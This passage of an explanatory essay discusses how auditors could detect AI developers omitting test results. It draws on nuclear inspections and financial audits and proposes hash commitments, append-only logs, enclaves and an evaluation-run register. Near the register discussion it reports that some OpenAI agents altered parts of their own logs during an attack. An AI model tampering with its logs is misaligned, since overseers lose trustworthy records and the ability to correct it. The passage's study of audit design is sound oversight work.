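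Google also had some success in June, when the judge said it deserved more information about the committee (May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*). By November, the committee was advising the court on how Google could share search results with generative AI companies (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The public may never learn whether the committee catches Google leaving something out, because the committee's reports are confidential and its members cannot speak publicly about its work.

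Google's overseers know which company's systems to inspect, but nuclear inspectors had to start looking for sites that a government had never declared. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year to inspect the facilities Iraq had declared. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but inspectors had no hard information. In 1991, they discovered that Iraq had a clandestine weapons program.

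Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies affirmed that it had to verify that a country's declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gave inspectors further legal powers in countries that accept it. These powers let the IAEA draw conclusions about whether a country has undeclared nuclear material. For example, inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of uranium, which gives them evidence beyond what the government compiled.

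Looking for undeclared sites is much harder than counting declared material, because inspectors can't search every building in a country. Several countries have also refused to accept the Additional Protocol.

Direct access fails completely when a government ends it. As of November 2026, the agency had not been able to visit Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025. It had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in September. Without access, it could not conclude, as it usually would, that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It also did not know what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency did not say that Iran had diverted the material, and it acknowledged that the attacks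 had created an unprecedented situation.

### Making an omission expensive

Financial auditors can formally limit or withhold their assurance when they can't do all the necessary work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, they may give a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem, or disclaim an opinion, which means declining to give one. If the client imposed a significant restriction on the work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim.

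The standard also bars an auditor from writing that the accounts are fair "except for" a limit on the audit's scope, because readers would learn that the auditor had trouble but not what could be wrong with the accounts. The auditor must refer instead to the possible effects, such as an error in the value of a foreign subsidiary. The explanation must appear in the auditor's report, not in the company's notes.

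A listed company has a reason to supply the evidence its auditor asks for, because it needs an audit opinion that investors will accept. This incentive would be weaker for an AI developer that can release its model without anyone's opinion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors adopt a practice similar to that of financial auditors and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They would let an independent body settle disputes, since a company might have a good reason that the auditor doesn't accept.

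Fines can also make omissions expensive, but their effect depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that hiding a failed test is worth $10 million to a firm. If overseers discover 5 percent of such omissions, a fine deters the firm only if it exceeds

$10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million.

If half of all omissions are discovered, a $20 million penalty is enough to deter them. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too small even if every omission were discovered.

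Some rules put executives personally at risk by making them sign a statement, and what the statement covers matters a great deal. Google's officers and directors must certify every year that they have read the judgment, agree to obey it, and understand that disobeying it could put them in contempt of court. This makes it hard for them to plead ignorance of the rules, but they do not have to vouch for any record. Facebook's executives must certify that its privacy program complies. An AI executive could certify something more specific, such as that the auditor's list includes every test of a certain model between two dates, and name the teams that confirmed this. The executive would then have to ask those teams, though the teams may be wrong too, as Anthropic was about its 141,006 test runs.

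Employees can reveal omissions that executives don't know about or don't want to disclose. Suppose ten employees know that a test is missing from the auditor's list, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If only two employees know about an omission, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent. A company with segmented records is therefore less likely to be exposed by a whistleblower, even if it did not divide the records for that reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected reporting channels and rewards for employees who disclose omissions. To notice an omission, employees also need to know what the company has told the auditor. METR therefore asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's staff read the company's answers.

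A firm can escape many of these consequences if it can hire a more lenient auditor next time. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear security. They argue that an auditor chosen by the firm has a reason to be lenient so that it will be rehired, while one chosen by a public body has a reason to do good work. They acknowledge that this picture is idealized, since many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work that creates conflicts of interest. They did not measure how well the regimes worked, but in the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully under a system in which plants no longer chose or paid them.

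An audit pool for AI could charge each developer a fee based on its size and have a public agency assign the auditors, so developers could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. But if only two or three organizations can do the job, random assignment changes little, and losing access to one company would still hurt an evaluator that studies all of them. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments do the most safety-critical model tests themselves, which might take hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction.

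### What an evaluator should say about a redaction

Under its October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, METR can tell readers what kind of information the company removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. A stronger rule would also require the evaluator to explain how the removed information could affect the conclusions, much as a financial auditor must explain a qualified opinion.

An evaluator could write, "At the company's request, we removed four pages about training methods. They contain most of the evidence for our estimate, so readers who have not seen them should treat the estimate as our judgment." A reader would learn much more from this than from a black bar labeled "commercially sensitive".

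The rule can fail if the company insists on a category so broad that it tells readers nothing, or if the evaluator wrongly thinks that a passage doesn't matter. Even a truthful description can give away a secret, such as the existence of a new training method. Someone other than the company and the evaluator should therefore be able to read the full text. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also recommend systematic comparisons of public and private documents. METR made such a comparison and found the doubt that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

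### Four technical aids

Cryptography can help with some of these problems by letting a company prove something about a record without handing it over.

A **hash commitment** shows that a file has not changed. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the fingerprint from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

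A company could use this as follows:

1. Before a test, it writes down how it will score the results.
2. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to the auditor.
3. After the test, it gives the auditor the file.
4. The auditor computes the fingerprint again and checks that it is the same.

The random number stops the auditor from guessing the contents early. If the file contained only a score from 0 to 100, the auditor could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

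The commitment shows that the company did not change its scoring rules after seeing the results, but not that the rules were sensible or that the company made only one commitment. A company could commit separately to ten files, each with different rules, and later reveal whichever made the model look best, so the auditor needs to know how many commitments the company made.

An **append-only log** deals with this partly by including in each new entry the fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Changing entry 51 to fix this breaks the link to entry 52, and so on to the end. An auditor who has the latest fingerprint can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log. Web browsers rely on public logs with a similar design to expose improperly issued security certificates.

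A log can also combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. The company can then prove that an entry is in a log of 10,000 by showing about 14 fingerprints, without revealing the other entries. The main weakness is that a company could keep two logs and show them to different people. Overseers can prevent this by comparing the latest fingerprints they have each received, or by having the company publish the latest one.

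A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see or change what happens inside. It can help when a developer won't share its model and an evaluator won't share its questions. They agree on a testing program and send the encrypted model and questions to the enclave. The chip runs the test, releases the score, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Each side can check the signature.

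According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws in enclaves before. The evaluator also needs to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and want to prove to a color-blind friend that their colors differ. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be

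(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001.

After 20 correct answers, your friend can be almost certain that the colors differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

A developer could similarly publish the fingerprint of its model and prove that a model with that fingerprint got 63 of 100 questions right, while keeping the model secret. Unlike an enclave, this does not require trusting a chip. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test, so the method is hard to use on large models.

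These tools can show that a record has not changed or that a particular test ran as described, but they can't show that the developer logged every test. A developer could test ten variants, hide nine of the results, and still use any of these tools honestly for the tenth.

### A register of evaluation runs

To find unlogged tests, an auditor needs to compare the log with a record that the company keeps for another purpose. AI developers already have one, because large models need expensive chips and companies track who uses them. The following hypothetical design uses those records:

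1. The software that launches a test gives it the next number in a sequence. Before the test starts, it records the time, the model's fingerprint, the name of the test and the settings.
2. When the test ends, the software adds the score, the chips and time used, and a fingerprint of the transcript. If the test crashed or someone canceled it, the entry says so.
3. Every night, the company computes a fingerprint of the whole register and sends it to the auditor and one other outsider.
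4. Every week, a program compares the register with the records of all jobs that ran on the company's chips.
5. The auditor chooses random entries from the register, asks for the transcripts, and checks them against their fingerprints.
6. The auditor asks about every gap and reports how many the company could not explain.

Suppose the developer announces that its new model scored 63 percent. The register shows that runs 4,101 to 4,110 were the same test on ten variants. The auditor can ask for the other nine scores and work out how much of the 63 percent was probably luck. Because each run got its number before anyone knew the score, the developer can't remove the runs with low scores without leaving a gap in the numbering.

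Most discrepancies will have an ordinary explanation, which the auditor can check.

| Discrepancy | Possible innocent cause | What the auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A number is missing | The software crashed while launching a test | The error log |
| A computing job has no number | An engineer was fixing a program | The program and its output |
| A number has no computing job | The test ran on a rented computer | The provider's invoice |
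| A transcript doesn't match its fingerprint | Someone converted the file to a new format | A backup of the original |
| A transcript no longer exists | The company deleted it under a privacy rule | The deletion record |

### Would the register work?

The most serious threat is a test that never gets a number. Suppose the company runs 200,000 computing jobs in a month, of which 10,000 are registered tests and 100 are unregistered tests that staff have labeled as training. If the auditor picks 300 of all the jobs at random, the chance of including at least one of the 100 is

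1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14.

Reaching 95 percent would take about 6,000 jobs. Checking every job automatically would be better, and the PCAOB also suggests this when auditors can automate a procedure. A program could flag any job that loaded a finished model and produced a lot of text without changing the model, because tests usually look like this. People would then need to examine only the flagged jobs.

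Comparing total computing use is a weaker check. If the register accounts for 480,000 chip-hours and the company's testing computers used 500,000, the missing 20,000 could be about 400 unregistered tests of average size, a single very large one, or just crashes and idle time. A short test with a few dozen questions might use too little computing to show up in the total.

Some tests would escape both checks. An employee could test a model by hand through the company's ordinary chat service, or the company could pay a contractor to run the test elsewhere. The auditor could look for payments to contractors, but the manual test might leave no useful trace. A company could also falsify both the register and the computing records. If different teams kept them, more people would have to cooperate, and any of those people could report it.

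The tested models could also tamper with the register. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack altered parts of their own logs, so the register has to run on a system the tested models can't reach. The nightly fingerprint also leaves up to a day in which someone could change an entry unnoticed. Sending one every few minutes would shorten this period at little extra cost.

Honest deletion is easier to handle. A company may have to delete a transcript because it contains personal information, or may want to save storage space. It can keep the register entry and record in it the date of the deletion, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The auditor can then count the deletions and check whether they are unusually common for tests with worrying results.

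Suppose the auditor asks for 200 random transcripts and the company has deleted 6 of them. The auditor can follow the PCAOB's approach to missing paperwork by assuming that all six showed a serious problem and checking whether the conclusion still holds. If the other 194 are fine, the sample still supports a claim that fewer than 10 percent of runs had serious problems, because 6 of 200 is only 3 percent, but it no longer supports a claim that fewer than 1 percent did. The auditor should say so even if nobody meant to hide anything. The PCAOB treats evidence lost under the company's own retention policy as a possible reason to qualify an opinion, just like evidence that managers refuse to share.

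The time required depends mainly on how many gaps people have to investigate. If 1 percent of 10,000 runs a month raise a question and each takes half an hour to resolve, the work takes 50 hours a month, which a large developer could manage. But Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its fourth hacking incident, and spending half an hour on each of 1 percent of those would take more than two million hours. A company testing on that scale would have to give one number to each batch of similar runs, record how many runs the batch contained, and let software resolve the routine gaps.

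The register could also be a security risk, because it would list unreleased models and the dangerous abilities the company is testing for. But the auditor can read the register and transcripts on the company's premises, so the list doesn't need to leave, and the fingerprints are useless to a thief. Transcripts about biological weapons could go only to specialists with the right clearance.

A company could limit access further by giving some of the work to its own internal auditors, who report to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an in-house team reduces the security risk but raises more doubts about independence. They see advantages in a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists who get different levels of access. For the register, internal auditors could investigate the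 daily gaps, and an outsider could repeat a random share of their work without telling them beforehand which cases it would check.

### How much could each level of audit detect?

The register would help an auditor find missing tests, but a company could also leave out a model, a training run or an entire project. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe but miss a riskier internal system. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an audit would need to cover to rule out different kinds of omission.

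| Level | Time and access | Omissions it could detect | Omissions it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks, with access to several versions of a model and a little private information | Obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Undisclosed models or training runs, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months, with internal documents, interviews, and samples of training and testing logs | Selective reporting of favorable test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
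| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties working together |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

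An auditor at the first level mostly takes the company's word. For example, they might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and say how long they looked and what access they had. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under review is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all the most capable AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

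The third level requires "compute accounting", tracking what a company's chips were used for closely enough to notice a large undisclosed project. It also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditor. The fourth level is modeled on the verification of arms control agreements and is meant for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the company, and employees could earn rewards for revealing unrecorded computing.

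Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third or fourth. In January 2026, they thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The evaluation register would be most useful at the second level, where the auditor looks for selectively reported results. Comparing the register with computing records is a small version of the accounting needed at the third level. METR's work at Anthropic in the fall of 2026 already had several features of the second level, but it examined the pace of AI research rather than the company's safety as a whole.
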